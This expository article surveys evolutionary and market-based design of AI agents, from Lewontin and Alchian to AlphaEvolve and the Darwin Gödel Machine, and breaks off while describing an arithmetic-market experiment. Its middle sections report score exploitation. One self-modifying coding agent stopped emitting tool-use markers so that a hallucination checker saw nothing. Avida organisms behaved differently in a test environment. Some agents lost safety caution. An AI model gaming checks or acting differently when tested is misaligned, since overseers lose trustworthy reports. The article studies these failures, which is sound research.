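# Evolutionary and market-based designs for AI agents and the biases they build in

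## What it means to design an agent by selection or by a market

Evolutionary design and market-based design both produce an artificial agent, a program that observes, chooses and acts, without specifying its behaviour in advance. In an evolutionary design, a population of agents competes at some task, and a procedure replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. In a market-based design, agents hold money, pay one another for resources or for the right to act, and are removed when they run out of money. Computer scientists have worked on such methods for half a century. The methods can now be applied to large language models, because a page of written instructions is enough to turn a model into an agent, and the same model can rewrite the page.

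A programmer who wants a program to route delivery vans round a city can write its rules by hand, such as visiting the nearest address first and refuelling at a quarter of a tank. The programmer can instead train a single system on an objective. A neural network proposes routes, a formula scores each route by the minutes it took, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve the score. A third option is to run fifty different routing programs for a week, replace the ten slowest with altered copies of the ten fastest, and repeat. This procedure only compares results, so nobody has to know in advance which changes will help, or why the fast programs are fast. Each copy also inherits whatever else its fast parent happened to do. Real systems often mix these methods, for instance by selecting among hand-written instructions for a model that a company has already trained.

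### Variation, heredity and unequal copying

Natural selection needs less biology than one might expect. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heritable fitness).

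A population will change as long as its members vary, some variants reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the differences. Lewontin pointed out that these conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so culture would serve as well as genes. He also noted that they don't require scarcity. For example, two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth undergo selection if one divides faster. Any entities that meet the conditions may evolve. A language-model agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) can meet them as soon as someone copies it, alters the copies, and copies the successful ones more often.

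Lewontin describes a test-tube experiment in which the biologist Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying errors produced mutant molecules, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes; without it, both doubled every minute. Fitness, the rate at which a variant survives or multiplies, always depends on the environment, and in an engineered system the environment is mostly a score or a balance of money.

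*Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness* (2022) disputes the third principle, arguing that selection does not require heredity. For a designer, the disagreement is partly about the word "selection". A single cull of random programs sorts them without copying, and it seems natural enough to call that selection too. But a cull can only return the best of the programs it started with, and gains accumulate only if the next round starts from copies of the winners.

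Selection can also act at two levels at once, in opposite directions. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle in the cell fluid suppresses the normal kind and so spreads inside the organism, although an organism with only the abnormal kind dies. Any design that lets the parts of one system compete has to account for the risk that the parts that win will harm the whole.

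The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be a variant's share of the population, *W* its fitness and *W̄* the average fitness of everyone. The share in the next generation is then

*p′ = pW / W̄*

This is the discrete form of the replicator equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) uses it to derive the continuous form, *dp/dt = p(W − W̄)/W̄*, for cases where shares change only slightly between generations.

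Suppose a variant starts at 1% of the population with fitness 1.1, while all the others have fitness 1.0. The average fitness is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1.0 = 1.001, so after one generation the variant's share is 0.011/1.001, or about 1.1%. But the ratio of the variant to the rest, which starts at 1 to 99, grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. It first exceeds one at generation 49, when 1.1 to the power *t* passes 99 and the variant holds about 52%. By generation 97 the variant holds over 99%. With an advantage of 1%, it would take 462 generations to pass the halfway mark, and if it left twice as many copies as its rivals, it would take seven.

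The computer scientist John Holland turned selection into an engineering method, the genetic algorithm, in a 1975 book. The algorithm writes each candidate solution as a string of symbols, scores it, copies high scorers more often, and makes new strings by splicing two parents together and by changing symbols at random. The step that produces a changed copy is called the mutation operator, and it need not be random. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) describes technology as an evolving system whose "mutations" often come from thought and design. A language model that rewrites a prompt is closer to that than to a copying error in RNA.

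### Prices, wealth and bankruptcy

In a market design, each agent has a balance of money called its wealth. It earns money by selling to other agents or the user, and it pays for what it consumes, including computing time. A bid is an offer to pay, and bids and asking prices together determine the sale price.

*Combining Agoric and Genetic Methods in Stochastic Design*, by Hall, Steinberg and Davison, describes Charles Smith, a system for automatic engineering design in which agents, or "firms", buy and sell pieces of a design. For each kind of good, the program ranks sellers from the lowest asking price up and buyers from the highest offer down, then pairs them in order for as long as the buyer offers more than the seller asks. All trades take place at the same price, halfway between the offer and the asking price of the last successful pair. If buyers offer 9, 7 and 4 and sellers ask 3,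 5 and 6, the first two pairs trade at a price of 6, and the third buyer and seller do not trade.

Between rounds of trade, Charles Smith runs a genetic algorithm on the firms, using their account balances as fitness. It builds new firms from parts of the rich ones and removes poor ones. Hall and colleagues describe a firm that spends $10 on each attempt at a component. A customer wants a component better than the one it already has, and about half the firm's attempts produce one. If the customer offered $10, the firm would lose money on average, and at $20 it would roughly break even. No firm has to work this out, because versions that charge too little quickly go broke, versions that charge too much sell nothing and slowly go broke from upkeep, and those in between prosper. The knowledge of the right price ends up in the make-up of the population, possibly without being in any single firm.

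The economist Armen Alchian had made the general point about human firms decades before. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists can do without the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Under uncertainty each action has a spread of possible outcomes, so "maximise profit" does not tell a firm which action to choose. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever they were trying to do. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon everyone still moving is on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. Similarly, if wages rise, firms that already use less labour relative to capital have lower costs than the others and survive more often. The average firm then uses less labour relative to capital, even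 if every businessman truthfully reports that he has not changed his workforce.

Bankruptcy alone produces only unequal survival, which is not enough for natural selection in Lewontin's sense. Alchian's travellers, for example, leave no offspring. Alchian filled the gap by treating imitation as the counterpart of heredity, innovation as that of mutation, and positive profits as that of selection. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea at length in a 1982 book. In their theory, firms run on routines, and successful firms grow at the expense of the rest. Collins, in *Nelson and Winter's An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, describes these routines as the economic equivalent of genes. Nelson (2017), in *Economics from an Evolutionary Perspective*, acknowledges that the parallel has limits. Most empirical studies find that a better practice spreads mainly because other firms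 adopt it, and less because firms without it fail. An AI designer can use either mechanism or both. If the program replaces each insolvent agent with a mutated copy of a wealthy one, the market is a selection process in Lewontin's sense.

The long survival of a business, or the wealth of one agent among thousands, is not evidence of skill until one knows how many started and how large their risks were. Alchian borrowed an example of survival by luck from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Alchian added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful.

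### Why designers want a market or an evolving population

Much of the case for markets goes back to Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy "never exists in concentrated or integrated form". It is scattered among people who know that a particular machine is idle or a particular ship has an empty hold, and most of it would be lost in any statistics sent to a central board. The price system, which Hayek compared to a system of telecommunications, lets people respond to this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a source of tin fails, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of users economise without knowing which happened.

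Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, applied this argument to software. They saw the operating system as a central planner that allocates processor time and memory by fixed rules, without information about which program needs them most. A common rule gives every running process an equal turn, so a process can enlarge its share by starting more processes. They proposed an agoric system (from the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place), in which the component programs, or "objects", own resources and trade them. Objects would bid for processor time at auction and pay rent for memory, and the system would evict those that could not pay. Objects could then make ordinary decisions by comparing costs. For example, an object should keep a stored result whenever storing it costs less than recomputing it each time it is requested. When the price of memory rises, objects discard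 the least useful stored results first, without a planner having to identify them.

Miller and Drexler expected computational markets to consist of "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", because negotiation and accounting use resources. Human economies contain firms that run on instructions instead of internal prices for the same reason. In small systems, the overhead would outweigh the gain. As evidence that simple programs could trade, they cited laboratory auctions in which people restricted to bids and acceptances soon reached theoretically optimal prices, and similar auctions between programs with simple decision rules. This evidence suggests that the trading can be efficient, but not that it serves the designer. Miller and Drexler said that leaving such decisions to software objects makes sense only if prices lead the objects to serve the general interest. Other designers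 have used internal markets to decide which part of a single agent acts next, as in Holland's "bucket brigade" payment rule, which is older than the agoric proposal, and the Hayek machine of the 1990s.

Evolution is also attractive because it can produce things that nobody thought of. *Comparative Ecology* observes that human bodies and languages, which no one designed, are far more complex than anything anyone could design. But the search is short-sighted. Alchian compared trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. Miller and Drexler thought markets handle this problem better than biology does, because an investor can keep a loss-making venture alive based on an argument about its future.

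### What survives, and whether anyone wanted it

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. Selection acts on what agents do, and the dispositions that produce successful behavior persist. Which dispositions persist depends partly on the other agents present, because in most populations worth studying, agents affect one another's success.

The standard example is the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973. Two animals contest a resource worth *V*. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent backs down, and an injured Hawk loses *C*, which is more than *V*. A Dove retreats from any fight, and two Doves share the resource. Let *V* be 4 and *C* be 10. Two Hawks then average −3 each, a Hawk gets 4 against a Dove, which gets 0, and two Doves get 2 each. A lone Hawk among Doves or a lone Dove among Hawks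 does better than its neighbours, so the population balances when the share of Hawks is *V/C*, or 40%, and both strategies average 1.2.

An animal that plays Hawk 40% of the time follows an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once the strategy is common, a small number of agents playing something else cannot displace it. Write π(*x* | *y*) for the payoff to *x* against *y*. A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative μ, either π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), or the two are equal and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ). An invader therefore either does worse against residents than they do against each other, or does equally well against residents but worse than they do against other invaders. Some games, including rock-paper-scissors, have no such strategy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A stable strategy may also pay less than an unstable one. The stable mixture in the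 example earns its members 1.2 each, while members of a population of pure Doves would earn 2 each.

A built-in bias is a systematic disposition that the selection or market process produces and the designer did not intend. Finding one requires distinguishing what the designer wants, what the process rewards, and what the surviving agents tend to do. People may set the reward deliberately, as a breeder does, or it may arise in an open environment that no one controls. In either case, the reward can differ from the designer's aim, and the survivors' behavior can differ from both, because a trait can spread without being rewarded if it accompanies a rewarded trait or if the mutation operator keeps producing it.

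*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case with agents built on a current language model. Twenty agents answered arithmetic questions for a fee, and mutated copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced the agents that went bankrupt. Anyone who runs an arithmetic service wants correct answers, but one version of the market paid the same for right and wrong answers and charged agents for each token, the unit of text that a model writes. Although no agent ever learned the payment rule, over 25 rounds the agents came to write about half as much, as expected from the charge, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

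## Evolutionary search and how it exploits the score it is given

The agents in that arithmetic market lost accuracy because the market did not reward it. Engineers who evolve programs ran into the same problem decades before anyone evolved language models. An evolutionary algorithm selects whatever raises the score, whether or not it is what the designer wanted.

### The steps of an evolutionary algorithm

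*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes a small experiment by John Long and colleagues. They bred swimming robots called Tadros to test whether backbones evolved in early fish because a stiffer body swims better.

The designer first decides which features may vary and encodes them as data, called a genome by analogy with biology. A Tadro's genome held two numbers, for the length and stiffness of its tail. Everything else about the robot stayed the same, so breeding could not have given it a second tail.

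A fitness function then scores each candidate. Three Tadros at a time swam towards a light in a water tank, and the score rewarded them for reaching it quickly, circling it closely, swimming fast and wobbling little. A designer who combines four measurements into one number has to decide how much extra wobble to accept for a faster swim. Selection will follow that weighting even if the designer chose it carelessly.

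The algorithm next chooses parents. One common method picks each candidate with a probability proportional to its score. Another, the tournament, draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of them. Larger tournaments favor high scorers more strongly. In a population of 100, the top candidate wins 2% of tournaments between two candidates and 10% of tournaments between ten, compared with a 1% chance of being picked at random.

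Parents produce children by recombination, mutation or both. Recombination takes part of the genome from each parent, so a long soft tail and a short stiff tail can produce a long stiff tail. Mutation changes a value, traditionally at random. Finally, the children replace some or all of the old population. Many algorithms keep the best few candidates unchanged so that the highest score never falls. Long's team made each new set of tails by hand from gelatine and stopped after ten generations. In software the same loop can run for thousands of generations, and engineers have used it to design a satellite antenna.

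### Keeping more than the highest scorers

A search that keeps only the highest scorers can get stuck, like Alchian's grasshopper, which could not leave the top of its own rock. Richard Lenski and colleagues found that reaching a higher score can depend on first accepting a lower one. They used Avida, a software world whose organisms are short programs that copy themselves. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) explains that an Avida organism copies its own instructions one at a time, with occasional errors, and gets extra processor time for performing computational tasks, which lets it copy itself faster.

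Lenski's group watched for digital organisms that could perform the hardest task available, determining whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) reports that about half the populations evolved this ability, several of them through mutations that lowered the organism's fitness. In two cases, such a mutation cut fitness by half. A strict cull at that point would have removed the ancestor of the organisms that later succeeded.

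Novelty search deals with this by dropping the goal altogether. The idea came from Picbreeder, a website where users breed images by choosing which ones to recombine and mutate. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, was breeding from an image that resembled an alien face when the eyes moved down and began to look like wheels. Soon afterwards Stanley had a picture of a car, without having set out to make one. Joel Lehman and Stanley turned the experience into an algorithm that selects whichever candidates behave least like those the search has already seen. A common measure of the novelty of a candidate *x* is

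*ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, μᵢ)*

The sum runs over the *k* candidates, past or present, whose behaviour is closest to that of *x*, and *d* measures the difference between two behaviours. For robots in a maze, *d* could be the distance between the places where they end up. The designer still has to choose *d*, so novelty search can still reward behaviour the designer did not intend. With that measure, a robot that reaches a new corner by slipping through a gap in a simulated wall gets the same novelty score as one that walks there.

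MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type. The designer picks a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm takes a candidate from the grid, mutates it, scores the child, and finds the cell that matches the child's behaviour. If that cell is empty or holds a lower scorer, the algorithm puts the child there. A low-scoring candidate can therefore survive until a better one of its own type appears.

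Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injury. The features were the share of time that each of the six feet touched the ground, and the score was walking speed. With five levels per foot, a grid of this kind has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After breaking a leg, the robot could use the collection of gaits to find, in under two minutes, one that still worked. The team assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground would stay empty, but the search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

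### Language models as mutation operators

Random changes work well for a number such as tail length but badly for computer code. A program of 1,000 characters, each with about 100 possible values, allows about 99,000 different single-character changes, and most of them break the program. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) points out that the number of possibilities grows very rapidly as changes combine.

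In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used a language model to mutate programs instead of changing them at random. The model had been trained on code edits and the short messages programmers wrote to describe them. For each mutation, the algorithm picked a generic message from a fixed list and had the model make a matching edit. With MAP-Elites selecting which programs to keep, the system produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that build simulated walking robots, a domain absent from the original model's training data. A new model trained on these programs could then produce a suitable walker for a given terrain.

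Language models can also recombine programs. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), the prompt contains several parent programs, and whatever the model writes next is the child. Across 10,000 attempts at the same walking robots, about 30% of a six-billion-parameter model's children were valid, which is a very good rate for a mutation operator. Larger models produced fitter and more varied robots. However, *Satori-SWE* (2025), which evolves repairs to faulty software, reports that conventionally trained models struggled to refine an existing repair.

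Using a language model to generate variants also changes where biases can come from. Lehman, Jain and colleagues valued language models for approximating the changes that people would probably make. The variants are therefore no longer spread evenly around the parent, but lean towards whatever is common in the model's training data. A population could drift in that direction even if doing so doesn't affect the score.

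### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, is the best-documented system of this kind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that begins with two things from the user: a program with the parts to be improved marked, and an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more numbers. The system then repeats these steps:

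1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt containing these programs, their scores and any background that the user supplied.
3. A language model proposes an edit, and the system applies it to the parent.
4. The evaluation function scores the result, starting with easy tests so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database.

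AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", separate subpopulations that keep one early success from taking over the whole database. A fast, cheap model supplies most of the edits, and a stronger model occasionally supplies better ones. AlphaEvolve evolves files of several hundred lines using thousands of model samples, whereas FunSearch, the team's previous system, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions.

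AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method for such matrices, from 1969, needed 49. A scheduling rule it wrote for Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another rule sped up a key calculation in training the Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. When Novikov and colleagues ran the system without evolution, giving the model the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, so the gains did not come from the language model alone.

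Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, extended the work to 67 problems. In most of their runs, the evolving program was a search method rather than a solution. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, so one slow call to the language model could lead to millions of quick trials. On an easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a weak model many times, for a few dollars in total. Runs that used only the strongest model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a weaker one, possibly because the weaker model added variety. Other groups have since built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius has announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available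 to the company's cloud customers.

Much of this success depends on the evaluation functions. For matrix multiplication, the evaluator rounds every entry to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so a method that is only approximately right gets no credit. The data-centre rule can only rank machines that another program has already found able to run the job, and Google tested it on recent workloads that the search had not seen. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier critical, but say that setting up a problem took them at most a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), by contrast, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The difference is plausible, since mathematical constructions often come with an exact definition of success, which many scientific aims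 lack.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same approach to the agents themselves. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

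The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and Python code that gives the model tools and a workflow. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examines records of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests this modified copy, the child, on 10 programming tasks, and on larger sets if it does well. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

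Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen as parents, but an agent's chance of being chosen falls as it has more children. A simple rule of this type weights each agent by its score divided by one plus its number of children. Under this rule, an agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1, and a childless agent that solves 30% gets 0.3, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to be chosen.

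After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind those of late 2026, so the comparisons matter more than the absolute scores. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. When they dropped the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad modification could hold back everything after it. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, much like the successful lineages in Lenski's experiment.

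*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats a group of agents, rather than a single agent, as the unit of evolution. Members share what they have tried, so a useful tool from one branch survives when that branch dies out. For the same number of evolved agents, the groups performed substantially better than agents that evolved separately. They also recovered from bugs in their own code in fewer rounds, because working agents guided the repair of faulty ones. The improvements were mostly to workflow and tools, and they carried over to other language models.

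Other successors change how the search judges or alters its agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the productivity of its line of descendants instead of by its own score alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine used fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a newer system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well. This removes a limit on improvement and leaves fewer parts of the process as the designer wrote them.

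### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers in digital evolution for first-hand accounts of surprising results. They selected 32 of the 90 submissions and sorted them into four categories: badly specified fitness functions, exploited bugs, legitimate solutions beyond what the experimenters expected, and resemblances to biology.

In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. Sims wanted them to walk, and scored their average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, some with a somersault to carry them further. Taller creatures scored higher because a rigid pole *h* metres tall that topples without slipping moves its centre sideways by about *h*/2 metres, an average of *h*/20 metres per second over ten seconds. A pole 20 metres tall would score as well as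 a creature walking at one metre per second, without muscles, joints or coordination. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being motionless towers. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. The recorded jumps improved almost tenfold, because the winners, long thin poles with heavy heads, toppled head first and swung their feet into the air instead of jumping.

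GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, scores a program by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, GenProg was used to repair a program that sorted numbers, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to that program and all its competitors. When a third score limited processor use, the evolved programs slept forever.

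An unexpected method can earn a high score legitimately. Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded Avida organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could sense the trail but not its end, so the researchers expected the best ones to overshoot by one step and take a small penalty. One population evolved an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman, Clune and colleagues list this among the legitimate solutions. A fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of another length, though, so its legitimacy depends on whether the aim was to follow this trail or trails in general.

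The most troubling case for anyone who hopes to test evolved agents also comes from Avida. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent them from also evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. Because the system eliminated only mutants that copied quickly during the test, it favoured those that copied slowly there and quickly everywhere else.

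Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the speed-giving tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance and copied faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment and eliminating any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

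The collection of Lehman, Clune and colleagues also includes these cases:

| Aim | Score | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an aircraft gently on a carrier | Low simulated stress on aircraft and pilot | Forces so large that the number overflowed and read as zero |
| Learn which foods are poisonous | Rewards for eating food, punishments for eating poison | Networks that ignored the items and simply alternated, because food and poison always came in turn |
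| Find a stable structure of carbon atoms | Low energy in a physics model | All the atoms at a single point |
| Win at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | Games won | Moves so distant that opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed |

A bias can also arise when the score is sound. Programs bred by random mutation tend to fill up with code that does nothing. Most mutations are harmful, so a program with more useless code is more likely to be hit where the damage doesn't matter, and its offspring survive. When researchers let the mutation rate evolve, it fell to zero, which protects good programs in the short run but ends the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine guards against a similar problem by admitting only agents that can still edit code.

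### Score exploitation in agents that revise themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a case similar to that of the program that deleted the answer files. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that, in long sessions, the language model sometimes made up its tool use, writing that it had run a set of tests and that all of them had passed when it had run nothing. They started a separate run of 150 rounds to fix this. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its code wrote markers into the record. A checking program looked for these markers in the model's own text, where they could appear only if the model was imitating a tool. The score ran from 0 to 2, averaged over three tasks.

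One agent reached a score of 1.67 without exploiting the checker. The changes in its lineage improved the logging of tool use and, among other things, tried removing invented tool use from the output. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker found nothing to report although the model still invented results. The agents could not see the checker's code in this run. Zhang and colleagues say that exploitation was more frequent when they could.

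The older programs found their loopholes through random change. A language model with access to the scoring code can read it and write an edit tailored to it. Whether the model meant to defeat the checker in this case is unclear, because the edit also looks like ordinary tidying of the log format, and its comments describe a move from text markers to a structured record. An innocent edit that happens to defeat the checker gets the same score as a deliberate one and produces as many descendants.

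In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked more widely for harm in agents that revise themselves through experience, and found it even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of past tasks. Others introduced security weaknesses into tools they made or reused. Unlike the blinded checker, these failures are closer to side effects on traits that nobody scored, since an agent can lose its caution without raising its score.

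### How much the cases prove

People submitted the anecdotes because they were surprising, and the editors then chose the best. Nobody counted the experiments in which the score worked as intended, so the anecdotes don't show how often it fails. Lehman, Clune and colleagues acknowledge that future work still has to measure how often such surprises occur. They say, from experience rather than measurement, that the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

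The literature also leaves out many ordinary failures, because researchers who find an exploit usually fix the score, rerun the experiment and publish only the version that worked. This bias runs opposite to that of the collection, which overrepresents spectacular failures. How far the two offset each other is unknown.

Exploits that are rare among random candidates still matter to a designer, because selection multiplies them. Suppose one program in 1,000 happens to exploit a loophole and so leaves twice as many copies as each of the others. A spot check of ten programs would almost certainly miss it. The ratio of exploiters to the rest starts at 1 to 999 and doubles each generation, so after ten generations they are the majority. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a loophole exists and that the search can reach it, but the anecdotes are weak evidence about how often a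 new project will have the problem.

The newer studies add some measurements, but none gives a general rate of score exploitation. Shao and colleagues searched for failures instead of waiting for reports of them. Zhang and colleagues compared hidden with visible checks, but gave no figures for the difference. Their more informative test moved agents to a benchmark on which they had not evolved, where tricks that worked on the original scoring system should be useless. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, close to the 30.7% solved by the agent that had evolved there, so most of its gain was real skill. In the opposite direction, the agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench result only from 20.0% to 24.5%, compared with 50.0% for the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences between the tasks, since SWE-bench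 often requires changes to several files and Polyglot mostly requires changes to one. That explanation is reasonable, but the scores alone cannot show whether an agent has specialised usefully or adapted to the quirks of one test.

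## How selection changes traits that nobody scored

Even when a score measures exactly what the designer wants, selecting on it can change traits the designer never measured. *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, a chapter of a LibreTexts online genetics textbook, describes how the biologist Wilkinson bred stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. In each generation, Wilkinson measured 50 males and kept the ten with the longest stalks relative to their bodies in some lines, and the ten with the shortest in others. After ten generations, the average ratio of stalk to body was 1.29 for males in the long-stalked lines and 1.14 for males in the short-stalked lines. The females' ratios had also diverged, to 0.90 and 0.82, although Wilkinson had chosen the females at random.

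The change in the females is a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selection on another trait that varies with it. Male and female proportions vary together genetically, so fathers with long stalks had daughters with long stalks.

### The breeder's equation

For a single trait, breeders predict the change from one generation to the next with

*R = h²S*

*S* is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. *h²*, the heritability, is the share of the variation that offspring inherit. If the parents average 10 units above the population average and the heritability is 0.4, the offspring will average about 4 units above the population average.

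Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, dealt with several traits at once. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, writes the resulting equation as

*Δz̄ = Gβ*

Here *Δz̄* lists the changes in the average of each trait. The selection gradient, *β*, lists how much each trait affects fitness when the others stay constant. *G* is a table of the heritable variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair. For two traits, the equation becomes

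*Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂*
*Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂*

Let trait 1 be the number of tokens an agent writes and trait 2 its accuracy, both scaled to have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.8. Suppose a market charges for tokens but doesn't reward accuracy, so the selection gradients are −0.5 for token use and 0 for accuracy. Token use then changes by 1 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.5, and accuracy by 0.8 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0 = −0.4. Accuracy falls 80% as much as token use, although accuracy itself has no effect on fitness.

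If the designer adds a small reward for accuracy, with a gradient of 0.2, accuracy still falls by 0.2. Keeping accuracy level takes a gradient of 0.4, but token use then falls by only 0.18, so the designer loses nearly two-thirds of the saving in tokens.

A trait can change in the opposite direction to the one selection favours. Of 634 Darwin's finches that biologists measured in 1976, 15% survived to the next year. According to figures in LibreTexts, selection favoured heavier birds with deeper bills and slightly favoured shorter bills. The average bill still became 3% longer in the next generation, because bill length has a genetic correlation of at least 0.9 with both weight and bill depth.

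The survivors' traits can therefore be misleading about what selection favoured. Lande and Arnold analysed 94 bugs, 39 of them alive, that were collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes (the middle part of the body) than the bugs that died. But among otherwise similar bugs, those with a larger thorax were more likely to survive. The storm had killed bugs with long wings, and these bugs also tended to have large thoraxes.

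The method only accounts for traits that someone has measured. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) reviews critics' argument that an estimated gradient is a hypothesis that needs an experimental test. For example, a bird in good condition may both grow a long tail and attract more mates, even if the tail itself doesn't attract them. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter, the response to one generation of selection is reasonably predictable, but the response over many generations is much less so because selection changes the genetic variances.

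### Two markets for arithmetic

In an artificial market, the experimenters write the payment rule, so they know what selection rewards. Pilgrim and colleagues relied on this in the arithmetic market whose agents lost accuracy when they had to pay for tokens. That market was one of three conditions, and they ran each one ten times for 25 rounds.

All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking off, and differed only in their system prompts. The first 20 prompts in each run were rewrites of a short instruction to answer arithmetic questions and submit a number. In every round, all the agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

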